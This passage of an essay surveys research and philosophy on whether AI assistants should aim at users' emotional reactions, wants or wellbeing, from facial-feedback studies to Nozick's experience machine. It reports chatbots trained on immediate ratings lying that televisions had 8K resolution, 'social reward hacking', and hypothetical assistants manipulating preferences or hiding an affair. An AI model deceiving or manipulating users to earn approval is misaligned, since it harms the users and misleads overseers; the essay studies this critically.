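For people with neither treatment, the network classified 62% of approvals and 31% of disapprovals as positive. A positive reading therefore doubled the odds that the person approved, the same ratio as in the jazz example. For people with both treatments, the figures were 79% and 25%, so a positive reading multiplied the odds by about 3.2.

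The team then used the recorded sessions to train Mario on the network's guesses instead of the real key presses. With guesses from the three less accurate groups, Mario did only slightly better than with random feedback. With guesses from the visitors who had both treatments, he scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 with perfect knowledge of which key people had pressed. Doubling the odds gave Mario some information, but too little to learn much from in this task. The test was also generous, because the network was given faces only from moments when the person was pressing a key. A system without keys would also have to detect when an expression was a reaction to Mario.

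The network was more accurate partly because visitors who knew their faces would count exaggerated their expressions. To that extent, they were using their faces to give deliberate input, much like pressing keys, as the user in *Face valuing* had. This complicates the view, because deliberate signals are closer to reported preferences than to spontaneous reactions.

### EMPATHIC and the brain's response to errors

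Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to remove that ambiguity. They told 17 people only that their reactions were being recorded for research. Each person watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid, earning 6 points for picking up a passenger and losing 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care how it did, and the researchers knew what they wanted.

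Six of the authors first tried the task themselves, watching the viewers' faces alongside a disguised version of the game and ranking the three kinds of object from best to worst. On average they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. One was clearly better than chance, at about 78%, so the faces did contain information about the ranking, but most of the six could infer little from them.

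The researchers then trained a network on facial movements and head motion to estimate which event a viewer had seen. The system started with all six possible rankings of the three objects equally likely and used Bayes' rule to update their probabilities with every reaction in an episode. On new episodes from the same viewers, its rankings were significantly better than chance. In a live trial with ten new people, the taxi updated these probabilities as it drove and acted on the most likely ranking. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it ended up giving the highest probability to rankings that lead to the best possible driving.

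The taxi comes closest of these systems to the modest view. It used the viewer's facial expressions to help infer what the viewer wanted, then drove accordingly. Once it had inferred that picking up passengers was good, it would keep doing so even after the viewer stopped smiling.

More recent work measures brain activity instead of facial expressions. When people see something go wrong, their brains quickly produce a characteristic electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. This response requires no deliberate action and would be hard to fake out of politeness. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used it to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without touching the clutter around it. A neural network estimated the probability that a brain recording showed an error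 response, and the arm received more reward when that probability was lower.

Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm rewarded only for finishing the task and penalized for collisions never succeeded. An arm given extra, hand-designed rewards for staying close to an ideal path succeeded in 54%. The difference between 39% and zero is clear, but results varied so much between runs that the difference between 39% and 54% is hard to interpret.

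However, nobody was watching this arm. The researchers replayed brain recordings of 12 people from an earlier experiment with a different robot. Because the arm learned from those people's reactions to other mistakes, the experiment can't show that it learned what they would have wanted it to do. Like surprise, the signal also doesn't distinguish what people want from what they expect. The earlier experiment provoked it by having a robot act in ways people didn't expect, so a robot that did something unexpected but better might provoke it too.

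The design also changed, with the brain signal fed directly into the reward alongside rewards for the task itself, so the arm was partly learning to avoid the reaction. Researchers have since gone further in that direction by training chatbots on the emotions of a simulated user. Commercial voice models such as Google's already adjust to frustration in ordinary conversation, where nobody has fixed the user's goal beforehand.

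### When nobody knows the right answer

In each of these experiments, the researchers had an independent way to find out what a reaction meant. The grip system had a button, the Mario study had keys, and the brain recordings came with labels showing when the robot had made a mistake. Cui's viewers wanted the taxi to do well because their pay depended on it. Without such checks, the calculation doesn't work, because someone has to supply the 60% and the 30%.

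Suppose the assistant with the jazz albums has only its camera, and over a year it finds that the woman smiles at 45% of the albums it plays. She might want half of them and smile at 60% of those and 30% of the rest. Or she might want half of them and smile at 30% of those and 60% of the rest, because she listens to music she loves with a straight face and finds bad music funny. Both cases produce the same 45%, so the camera can show that she smiles more at some albums than at others, but not which kind she wants, however long the assistant watches.

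A defender can reply that a system need not learn each person's reactions from scratch. Most people smile more at what they want, so a system could learn this general pattern where people's wants are known and apply it where they are not. Cui and colleagues have some evidence for this. They used the network they had trained on the taxi to judge a robot arm sorting cans into a recycling bin, working only from viewers' faces. When the researchers pooled the reactions, the network put about 85% of pairs of attempts in the right order. That is impressive for such a small data set, but these viewers had also watched the taxi, their pay again depended on the result, and they sat in a room with nothing else to react to. At home, someone who frowns while an assistant is talking may be reacting to something else.

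Fixed goals also limit the number of possible wants. The taxi chose among six rankings, and Wu's participants chose between Grace wanting John alive and wanting him dead. But the student with the essay might be frowning at the harshness, at one unfair remark, at her own carelessness or at the thought of the exam. Ong and colleagues think the hardest problem for their field may be representing emotions richly enough to capture such differences. Anger at a bad result differs from anger at an unfair process that led to it, and the models they review have no good way to represent what an emotion is about.

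The payments also made the five senses of preference agree, so a viewer's face was evidence of all of them at once. The student's frown is not evidence of all of them, because her preferences conflict. No experiment of this kind has tested whether a system can tell which preference a reaction reflects.

Treating reactions as evidence also does not guarantee that a system will use them for the person's benefit. A salesman who sees a customer wince at the price has learned what she wants and may use it against her. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, to infer their beliefs and make the messages more persuasive. They also point out that people who know a system is adapting to their faces may start to pose for it.

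The obvious remedy is to put a check back in, as in *Face valuing*, where the user still pressed the button, just much less often. An assistant could likewise ask now and then whether the user wants what it is doing, use her answers to learn what her smiles and frowns mean, and rely on those expressions in between. It would have to keep asking, because her expectations change as she gets used to the assistant. The designers would also have to choose what it asks, and their choice would determine what it learns. Checking the student's frowns against whether she closes the window will teach the assistant which comments drive her away, while checking them against what she thinks after the exam may teach it to leave the harsh comments in.

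## The view that AI should serve what people want or endorse, whatever they feel

If an assistant learns what its user's frowns mean by asking her questions, its designers need to know which answers matter. Cowen would have it ask how she feels. Others would have it find out whether she got what she wanted, whether she still stands by it a month later, or whether the assistant did its job properly. On any of these views, her smile or frown doesn't prove that the assistant served her well or badly.

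### Getting what you want

The simplest alternative to Cowen's target is to give people what they want. The philosopher Heathwood explains the underlying account of wellbeing in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. On this account, what is good in itself for a person is getting what she wants, and most defenders add that she benefits more from getting things she wants more strongly. Her desire is satisfied as soon as the thing she wants happens, even if she doesn't feel satisfied or know about it. A woman who wants her sister's operation to succeed gets what she wants when it succeeds, even if she is asleep on a plane. If it fails and someone tells her it went well, she feels relieved, but her desire is unsatisfied.

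Arthur Pigou represents a halfway stage in economists' move from pleasure to preferences. In 1920 he still thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he measured those states indirectly, through people's desires and the money they would pay. Cowen proposes the reverse, measuring the states directly and using them to define preferences.

One argument for the view is that it's hard to see how anyone could benefit from something she doesn't care about and never will. This applies to pleasure too. Heathwood finds it plausible that someone who knows pleasure well but wants other things more is better off with those other things. The student with the essay could be such a person, since she knows that praise is pleasant and asked for something else.

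*Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (Weijers, 2017) describes a well-known case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan in which a man feels satisfied without getting what he wanted. Two businessmen die believing that they had everything they wanted, including a loving wife, adoring children, a successful business and the respect of their community. The first was right, but the second man's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had been stealing from the business. Their lives felt exactly the same to them, but most people think the first man's life went better. A desire theorist can explain this by saying that the second man wanted a faithful wife and an honest partner but had neither.

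Weijers thinks the case is biased because one life has everything the other has, plus something that might be valuable. Anyone who is less than completely certain that only experiences matter should therefore take the extra. In the same way, someone who believes that only truth, beauty and friendship matter should still pick the happier of two lives equally rich in them. Weijers prefers a case that makes people choose between more happiness and more truth. In his version, Jenny loves sharing arguments against religion with her husband, Fred. He secretly converts, keeps up the conversations for her sake and becomes a more attentive husband. She never finds out, and she is happier than she would have been if he had never converted. It is much less obvious which of these lives is better for Jenny.

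His complaint is about using the businessman to refute hedonism. Designers can learn something simpler from the case: aiming at a person's contentment gives an assistant different reasons than aiming at what he wants. Suppose the businessman had a home assistant that could read his family's messages. If it aimed at his contentment, it would have a reason to hide the affair from him. But he wanted a faithful wife, not just the belief that he had one, so an assistant that aimed at what he wanted couldn't count his contentment as success.

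### The thing wanted and the fact of getting it

In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) disagree about what is valuable when someone gets what he prefers. Suppose Ronnie wants to dance, and he dances. Rabinowicz defends the object interpretation, on which the dancing is valuable, while Österberg defends the satisfaction interpretation, on which the valuable thing is the fact that Ronnie's preference has been met. "Satisfaction" here means that the preference is met, not that Ronnie feels satisfied. If he wanted his old school to stay open, there could be value in its staying open on either interpretation, even if he never heard the news.

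Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, sides with the object interpretation, partly because it fits how people think. Ronnie, for example, looks forward to the dancing at a party, rather than to the more complicated state of affairs in which he wants to dance and that desire is met. But Van Weelden also grants that the two interpretations may always give the same answer about how well off a person is, so the dispute seems to have little practical importance.

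Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that a preference can be satisfied by changing the facts to fit the preference or by changing the preference to fit the facts. This distinction seems to matter more in practice when a system can influence what people want. Suppose an assistant can't get a student's essay above a mediocre standard. It could persuade her that a mediocre essay is all she ever wanted, so that she has what she wants. This is a success if what counts is that her preferences are met, but a failure if what counts is getting the good essay she originally preferred.

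The object interpretation gives this protection only if it keeps using people's original preferences. Rabinowicz's version does roughly this. Suppose we prefer, for its own sake, that rainforests survive, even for a world in which we had stopped caring about them. Then their survival would be valuable in that world too. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) object that such a view is no longer about anyone's welfare, and van Roojen (1996) adds that it could recommend outcomes that nobody in the situation wants. Van Roojen suggests letting what is valuable depend on what people in each situation would want under good conditions for judging.

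A similar problem arises when people change their minds. If an assistant held the student to Monday's request, it would still be giving her harsh comments on Friday, after she had thought it over and asked it to stop. But if it always followed her latest wish, it could easily succeed by changing what she wishes for. Designers need a rule about which changes of mind to respect, and neither interpretation provides one.

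### What a desire-satisfying assistant would do with a frown

Such an assistant would first work out what the student wants for its own sake, which probably isn't harsh comments. Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. If she cancels the trip, the snow does her no good. Likewise, if the student wants harsh comments only because she thinks they will improve her essay, harsh comments that don't improve it do her no good.

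The assistant would therefore judge its success mainly by the essay, checking whether she has sharpened the thesis and whether the third paragraph still repeats the second. It could still learn from her frown that it had misunderstood her request, or how much she minds being stung. She presumably wants not to be stung, and the assistant should weigh that desire against her others. It would aim to make her feel good only when she wants that, as when she asks for a joke to calm her down before the exam.

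The main difficulty is that people sometimes want things because they are misinformed. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He lists nine philosophers who think defective desires like this one refute the simple theory, including James Griffin, who calls the objection "overwhelming". Heathwood thinks the theory survives. He argues that eating the pie is good in itself but bad overall, because being ill would frustrate many of his other desires, such as going on a hike.

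That reply may save the theory, but it makes the assistant's job much harder. To know whether to hand over the pie, the assistant has to predict how eating it would affect everything else the person wants. The student may be mistaken about herself in the same way. If she tends to abandon work after harsh criticism, her request for harshness conflicts with her wish for a good essay, and the assistant can't serve both.

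### What people would want if they knew more

A more common reply is to count only what a person would want if she knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts. Someone who knew about the allergy would probably not want the pie. This is one version of endorsed preference. AI researchers have proposed systems that apply it by estimating what their users would prefer with better information or after more thought.

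Fanciullo's worry about idealised selves applies here too. In Griffin's example, giving him caviar now would not benefit him, even if he would want it once he had acquired the taste. Philosophers often respond by asking what the informed person would want for her actual, uninformed self. An expert version of the student might find it enough to be told that her argument "begs the question", but that expert would want someone to explain to the actual student that she has assumed what she is trying to prove.

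But informed advisers could also look down on the person they advise. A brilliant version of the student might think that anyone who writes so badly deserves to be humiliated. Designers could stipulate that the adviser cares only about what is good for the student, but they were relying on the adviser to tell them what that is.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

An assistant can avoid some of these puzzles by asking the actual person after she has found out how things went. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method meant to address a weakness in ordinary human feedback. A person who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation often doesn't know yet whether its advice was good, so her rating depends on a prediction that the chatbot has just been influencing.

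In simplified form, they compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = Σₛ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σₛ w(s) × U(s)

Here *s* is a way the world might be, and U(s) is how much the user would benefit if it were that way. In the first formula, b(s) is how likely she thinks *s* is after talking to the chatbot. In the second, w(s) is how likely *s* is according to a separate model of the world, whose predictions don't depend on anything the chatbot told her.

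Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A purchase that meets her need at the lowest available price scores +1, a purchase that doesn't meet it scores −1, and no purchase scores 0. The chatbot tells her that one of the sets is 8K, and she becomes 90% sure of it. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. Had the chatbot told the truth, she would have bought nothing and scored 0 either way. Lying therefore earns the chatbot better feedback than telling the truth if the feedback is based on foresight, but worse if it is based on hindsight. The model of the world may be inaccurate, but the chatbot gains nothing by lying to the shopper, because the lie can't make the model more favourable.

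Real consequences take time and can hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A large language model played the customer, predicted what would happen after the customer's decision, and chose the better conversation in each pair it compared. The researchers trained smaller models on 10,000 such comparisons for each of three tasks: advising shoppers, recommending restaurants and helping students choose courses. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see a table of each product's features.

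When the simulated customer gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the customer fell, eventually below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customer saw the simulated outcome before giving feedback, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that no television in the shop was 8K.

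The team then tested both kinds of model with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement (such as 8K resolution), asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The benefit scores in the table are on the same scale as in the television example, where the score for a suitable product falls as the buyer overpays.

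| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, the worse chatbot is rated slightly higher. A developer who saw only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Nobody measured smiles in this study, but a smile at the end of the conversation would also have come before the bad news, so it would probably have been just as misleading.

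The experiment is better evidence about the effect of being informed than about the effect of reflecting. Participants didn't choose their requirements, and the buyers learned one fact about a product a few moments later, so nobody had to reconsider whether 8K resolution was worth wanting. The student's case requires both information and reflection. A developer using this method could show her, or someone judging on her behalf, the mark each set of comments would probably lead to before asking which set was better. An assistant could also wait until she gets her mark in the real exam. Her relief then would be better evidence than her frown, because she would know more of the facts.

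### Reflection is costly and can be steered

Waiting for people to reflect is slow and takes up their time. Few users will want to review last month's conversations, and the student needs her comments before the exam. Simulating hindsight takes less time and effort, but the feedback is then only as accurate as the simulation. Liang and colleagues concede that a simple prediction may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages, as the effects of criticism on a young writer do.

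Reflection can also help create the preference it is meant to uncover. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that asking people about their preferences has this effect. In a classic experiment, people were more willing to favour a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, though the odds were identical. After making a choice, people also tend to think better of what they picked and worse of what they turned down, mostly when they had no firm preference to begin with. The student may therefore be glad of the harsh comments partly because she chose them. She is also likely to answer more warmly if the assistant asks whether she is glad of "the tough feedback that got you through" than if it asks whether she would put up with that again.

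Hindsight doesn't solve this problem, because the formulas above assume that the shopper's values stay fixed even when her beliefs about the television are wrong. An assistant could gradually teach the student to value its own style of criticism, and she could then sincerely approve of it after the exam, knowing all the facts.

### Norms that suit a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that these difficulties are a reason to stop using anyone's preferences as the target. In their view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking of X above Y leaves out most of what a system would need to know to help in a new situation. Preferences also change. When someone learns new facts, it makes sense to side with her later preferences. But her preferences may also drift, or change because she deliberately takes up a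 new way of life or adapts to an addictive or oppressive environment. In those cases the later preferences aren't better informed than the earlier ones, so a system needs a standard other than the preferences themselves to choose between them.

They propose aligning a system with norms that suit its role. They argue that developers already do this to some extent, even when they describe their work as matching human preferences. A rater who helps to train a chatbot is usually asked something like how well a reply follows the instructions. Her rating is evidence about the standard for a good reply of that kind, rather than about what she wants for herself.

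The standard for a general-purpose assistant would be what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants, or that her wishes in one setting carry over to another. It respects her values, which may take priority over what she has just asked for, and lets them develop without manipulating them. It also takes other people into account, so it might refuse to help her hurt someone.

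They add that some options can't be compared on a single scale. A viewer choosing between an awe-inspiring film and an amusing one may have no correct way to weigh awe against amusement. A good assistant would describe both films and leave the choice to her.

How the assistant should help the student depends largely on its role. An editor might rewrite her third paragraph, but a tutor should explain what is wrong with it and let her rewrite it, even if she would be happier to have it done for her. A competent tutor also notices a frown and checks whether the student has understood the comment, so reading emotional signals would be part of tutoring well, though the tutor's job would not be to produce pleasant emotions.

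Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards for a good tutor, and they don't claim to have a definitive list. But teachers disagree about how blunt to be, and the standards they could all accept may be too vague to help. For example, "be honest and respectful" doesn't settle whether to tell a discouraged student, the night before her exam, that her conclusion doesn't follow.

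### Wellbeing over weeks and months

If norms are too vague, designers could aim for people's lives to go well. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for users' long-term wellbeing. They don't object to targeting immediate preferences for coding or summarising, but they are concerned about doing so for relationships, hard decisions and self-improvement, where the answer someone wants to hear is often not the one that helps.

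They define wellbeing as how far a conversation supports a person's functioning and life over the longer run, as opposed to their mood. They point out that an athlete can be proud while in discomfort, and that someone can enjoy a cigarette while despising the habit. In their main example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals. Replying "They're probably just busy" is fine once, but repeating it for weeks can stop the user from facing the situation, and rating each reply separately would never reveal that problem.

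To train for longer-term results, a developer has to work out which of many replies deserves the credit or blame. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of signal:

1. The cheapest are features of a single reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether it invites the user to see the other person's side. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes.
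2. A model could learn to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, and its predictions could serve as rewards along the way.
3. The most expensive signal is a direct comparison of whole histories, preferring those that end in less regret or greater clarity. Someone has to follow up with the users days or weeks later to collect it.

Emotional signals play a limited role in this scheme. The assistant would watch for trends, such as growing distress or repeated requests for reassurance, and respond by slowing down, pointing out the pattern or suggesting outside help. It should not change course just because the student sounded stung once, but if she sounded more miserable with every essay, it should ask whether she wanted to work differently, regardless of her marks.

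Any such standard of wellbeing risks paternalism, because someone other than the user decides what is good for her. Anderson and colleagues respond by making the mode optional and letting users pick the assistant's role. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with her, and a "coach" challenges her. The student who asks for harsh comments is roughly asking for a coach. When it pushes back, a coach must give brief reasons connected to the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it or switch it off.

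This answers much of the objection, though the authors admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. It also makes the scheme depend on reported preferences again, because the student gets a coach only if she chooses one in advance. The people who would gain most from being challenged may be the ones who choose the concierge.

### When the relationship changes the person

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, raise a problem for every target discussed so far: months of talking to an assistant may change what a person wants and how she judges the assistant, among other things. They use *socioaffective alignment* to mean the study of how to make AI systems serve human goals while taking account of how a system and its user influence each other socially and emotionally. They expect this influence to grow as assistants remember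 more about their users and do more for them, since both make an assistant feel harder to replace.

They warn of *social reward hacking*. A system rewarded for long conversations or high ratings can get them by using social cues to shape its user's preferences and perceptions in ways that harm her wellbeing, even if nobody intends it. They quote a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without having wanted or expected to, and who described being "emotionally hijacked". While it lasted, he enjoyed talking to it more than to "99% of people", so live readings of his mood might well have been very positive.

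Kirk and colleagues don't propose a single quantity for systems to maximise. They draw on a psychological theory in which people need competence, autonomy and relatedness, and they derive a question from each:

- Competence: should an assistant cater to what someone wants now, or challenge her for the sake of what she could become?
- Autonomy: how can her choices stay her own when the assistant keeps influencing her preferences?
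- Relatedness: how should she balance an AI companion's support against her need for other people?

All three apply to the student once she has used an assistant for a year instead of an evening. The gentle assistant may have made her worse at taking criticism, and so made her prefer gentleness more than she used to. The authors mention deliberate friction as one remedy, such as making her attempt a revision before she sees any suggestions, so that she doesn't lose the ability to revise alone. She may also have stopped showing drafts to friends, who reply more slowly and less tactfully. Her growing pleasure in the assistant's company could mean that it is helping her or that she is becoming dependent on it.

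The proposal is better at identifying these conflicts than at resolving them. A teacher who criticises the student's writing also changes what the student wants, and most people would call that education. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. Until someone can separate them, a designer who wants to protect the student's autonomy will have to rely on their own idea of how the student should develop, which raises the worry about paternalism again.

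### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

The companies that build the most widely used assistants combine several of these targets. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about how long people spend with ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came for, which is close to desire satisfaction. OpenAI also said that it looks at whether people come back, because returning suggests that they found the product useful. Coming back is a chosen preference. The two measures give opposite results in the student's case, because she got the harsh comments she came for but went to a different assistant the next day.

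In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company asks Claude to pay attention to what users want right now, the deeper goals behind their requests, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. By this test, Claude could rewrite the student's paragraphs if she only needed a tidy cover letter, but not if she were trying to learn to write.

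## Whether people want feelings or the things that cause them

OpenAI and Anthropic both write as if users want things besides good feelings, such as a finished task or a skill of their own. Step 1 of the argument allows for this if people want those things only for the feelings they bring. The student, for example, might want a better essay only for the relief. To test that, we would have to know whether she would choose the relief without the better essay or the better essay without the relief.

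### Three claims about feeling and desire

Three claims are easy to mistake for one another here:

1. People desire only felt states for their own sake, and want everything else as a means to them. Philosophers call this psychological hedonism.
2. Only felt states are good for people in themselves. This is hedonism about welfare.
3. People usually feel good when they get what they want.

Traditional hedonists are concerned only with pleasure and pain, while Cowen's definition of preference includes amusement and awe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes a way to reconcile the two views, by holding that states like these matter only because, and only when, they feel pleasant.

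The argument depends on the first claim. Its conclusion is that a system that raises emotional signals satisfies people's preferences, which follows only if those preferences are for feelings. The second claim is about what benefits people, which may not be what they want. Suppose a novelist wants above all to finish her book, but writing it makes her miserable. If only feelings are good for her, an assistant that persuaded her to take up gardening instead might improve her life, but it would not satisfy her preference. Bentham made both claims in the same passage, which may be one reason people confuse them.

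The third claim is probably true most of the time, but it is too weak to support step 1. A kitchen gets warm whenever someone bakes bread, but the baker doesn't want a warm kitchen, and turning up the heating won't give him bread. The third claim does support the modest view, on which a smile is a clue that someone got what she wanted.

G. E. Moore thought people accepted psychological hedonism because they confused it with the more plausible claim that pleasure helps cause desire. In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he imagines wanting a glass of port. The idea of drinking it pleases him, and he is ready to accept that this pleasure helps cause his desire. But he already has that pleasure before he drinks anything, so it can't be what he wants. He borrows a phrase from F. H. Bradley to say that hedonists confuse "a pleasant thought" with "the thought of a pleasure". Moore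 adds that a desire for pleasure alone could not lead him to port rather than wormwood. This second point is weaker, since a hedonist can say he picks port because he expects more pleasure from it.

Bishop Joseph Butler objected to psychological hedonism in 1729. He pointed out that people desire esteem, love and knowledge, and argued that the pleasure of getting them depends on already wanting them. Eating would be no more enjoyable than swallowing a stone if people had no appetite for food. Similarly, a good mark brings a student relief only because she cares about her marks. Butler's argument works less well for pleasures that come as a surprise, such as a baby's first taste of something sweet.

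Many people end up talking about feelings when someone presses them about their goals. *What are Emotions?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking people what they ultimately want and why. They often answer that it would make them feel happy or accomplished, but say no when asked whether they just want the feeling. The author doesn't think people want only emotions either, and wants to make kinetic sculptures for no further reason. One commenter suggests that people hear "why?" as a demand to justify themselves. A feeling is a good answer to that demand because nobody asks why you want to be happy, so these answers may reflect the norms of polite conversation more than what people want.

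Another commenter imagines two operations. The first would make you feel happy about something that had not happened. The second would let it happen but leave you permanently unable to feel happy about it. The commenter expects most people to refuse both operations because they want both the thing and the feeling. If so, step 1 is wrong, and so is the view that the feeling is only a by-product, like the heat in the baker's kitchen.

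### The experience machine

The first of those operations resembles the best-known thought experiment on this subject. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) asks readers to imagine that neuropsychologists can stimulate their brains to give them any experience they like. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose their experiences for the next two. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after others.

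Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into a machine that could give us any experience we wanted, and he gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has floated in the machine's tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out versions of the argument against hedonism in numbered premises. Adapted to step 1, it runs as follows:

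1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life outside it.
2. If people ultimately wanted only to feel good, most of those who understood the offer would accept it.
3. Most people who understand the offer refuse it.
4. So most people want something besides feeling good.

Philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue against hedonism about welfare. That argument has to show that reality is good for people. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains, the fact that most people value reality doesn't prove this, any more than the popularity of money proves that everyone should want to be rich. Step 1 is a claim about what people prefer, so the argument against it doesn't need to show what is good for them. It still depends on people refusing the machine because they value reality.

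Most people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) surveyed 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them (about 84%) preferred reality. In PhilPeople's 2020 poll of philosophers, *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter and 13% said they would.

### Distrust and duty

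One reply is that people refuse because they don't believe the story. By Weijers's count, 34% of the students who refused rejected part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine would fail. Another 10% imagined it as scarier than Nozick described, and 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, a reason a hedonist could share. If these groups don't overlap and we ignore everyone in them, about 31 refusals and 13 acceptances remain, so roughly 70% of the remaining students would still refuse.

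Some of these answers may deserve to count. Weijers treated "unnatural" as a sign of an overactive imagination, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for not plugging in.

Other people refused to enter Nozick's experience machine because of their families. In a study by the philosopher Guido Löhr, one philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." This answer is good evidence that the person doesn't want only feelings, because he or she could have had the feeling of a happy family in the machine and turned it down for the sake of the actual one. It doesn't show whether the machine would be good for this person, because Nozick told readers to set family duties aside.

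### A preference for the life one has

A second reply is that people refuse because they dislike change. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the scenario. He asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine because of a mix-up. The blog post *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes the explanation they were given: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." They could stay, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to their real lives.

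In three versions of De Brigard's experiment, reported in The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of students chose to leave the machine when they knew nothing about their real lives, 13% when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people cared about reality as much as Nozick thought, far more should have left for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. He later added, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), that people may also be avoiding risk, and pointed out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there.

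The samples were small, and only 24 students answered the prison version. Leaving the machine also meant losing everyone they knew, which could by itself explain much of the reluctance. A wish to keep one's present life isn't a wish for a feeling either. If this reply is right, it weakens Nozick's case for reality but doesn't make step 1 any more likely, unless people chose to stay because they expected the change to feel bad.

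### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to remove the effect of familiarity by asking about someone else. In his story, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now pick one for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. Of the 77 students who read this version, about 55% said Boris should choose the machine.

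However, the question was what would be "the best thing for Boris to do for himself", so it tests the second claim, about welfare, rather than what anyone wants. This difference could explain why, in Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Researchers have taken this as a sign of bias, but people would also answer this way if they thought a pleasant life was good for a person and still wanted other things for themselves.

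Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that even the 55% needn't be hedonists. Someone can think that reality is good for Boris but that a great deal more pleasure would be better. Rowland cites De Brigard's results as support, because many more people chose to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison, as they would if they cared about both pleasure and reality. He then gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

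The form had no box for "it makes no difference", the answer a convinced hedonist would want to give. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 mentioned wanting it, and that people with no preference should have split about evenly. Weijers's objection to the deceived businessman case also applies to Rowland's version, because choosing reality doesn't make Boris any less happy. So Rowland's result shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

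### A pill instead of a tank

In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of people accepted a short version of Nozick's offer of an experience machine, but 53% accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences. A pill is more familiar than the machine's tank. It also leaves people's perception of the world alone, so they can keep their jobs and friends and feel better about them. Those who refuse the pill seem to want their feelings to suit their circumstances, which is different from wanting to live in the real world.

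A mood-reading assistant could offer something closer to the pill than to the tank, since a user who cheers up while talking to it still lives in the real world. Slightly more than half of these participants would have accepted the pill.

| Who answered | The offer | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers's students | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Philosophers polled by PhilPeople | Enter Nozick's machine | 13% |
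| Hindriks and Douven's participants | Enter a machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven's participants | Take a pill | 53% |
| De Brigard's students | Stay in; real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard's students | Stay in; real life is prison | 87% |
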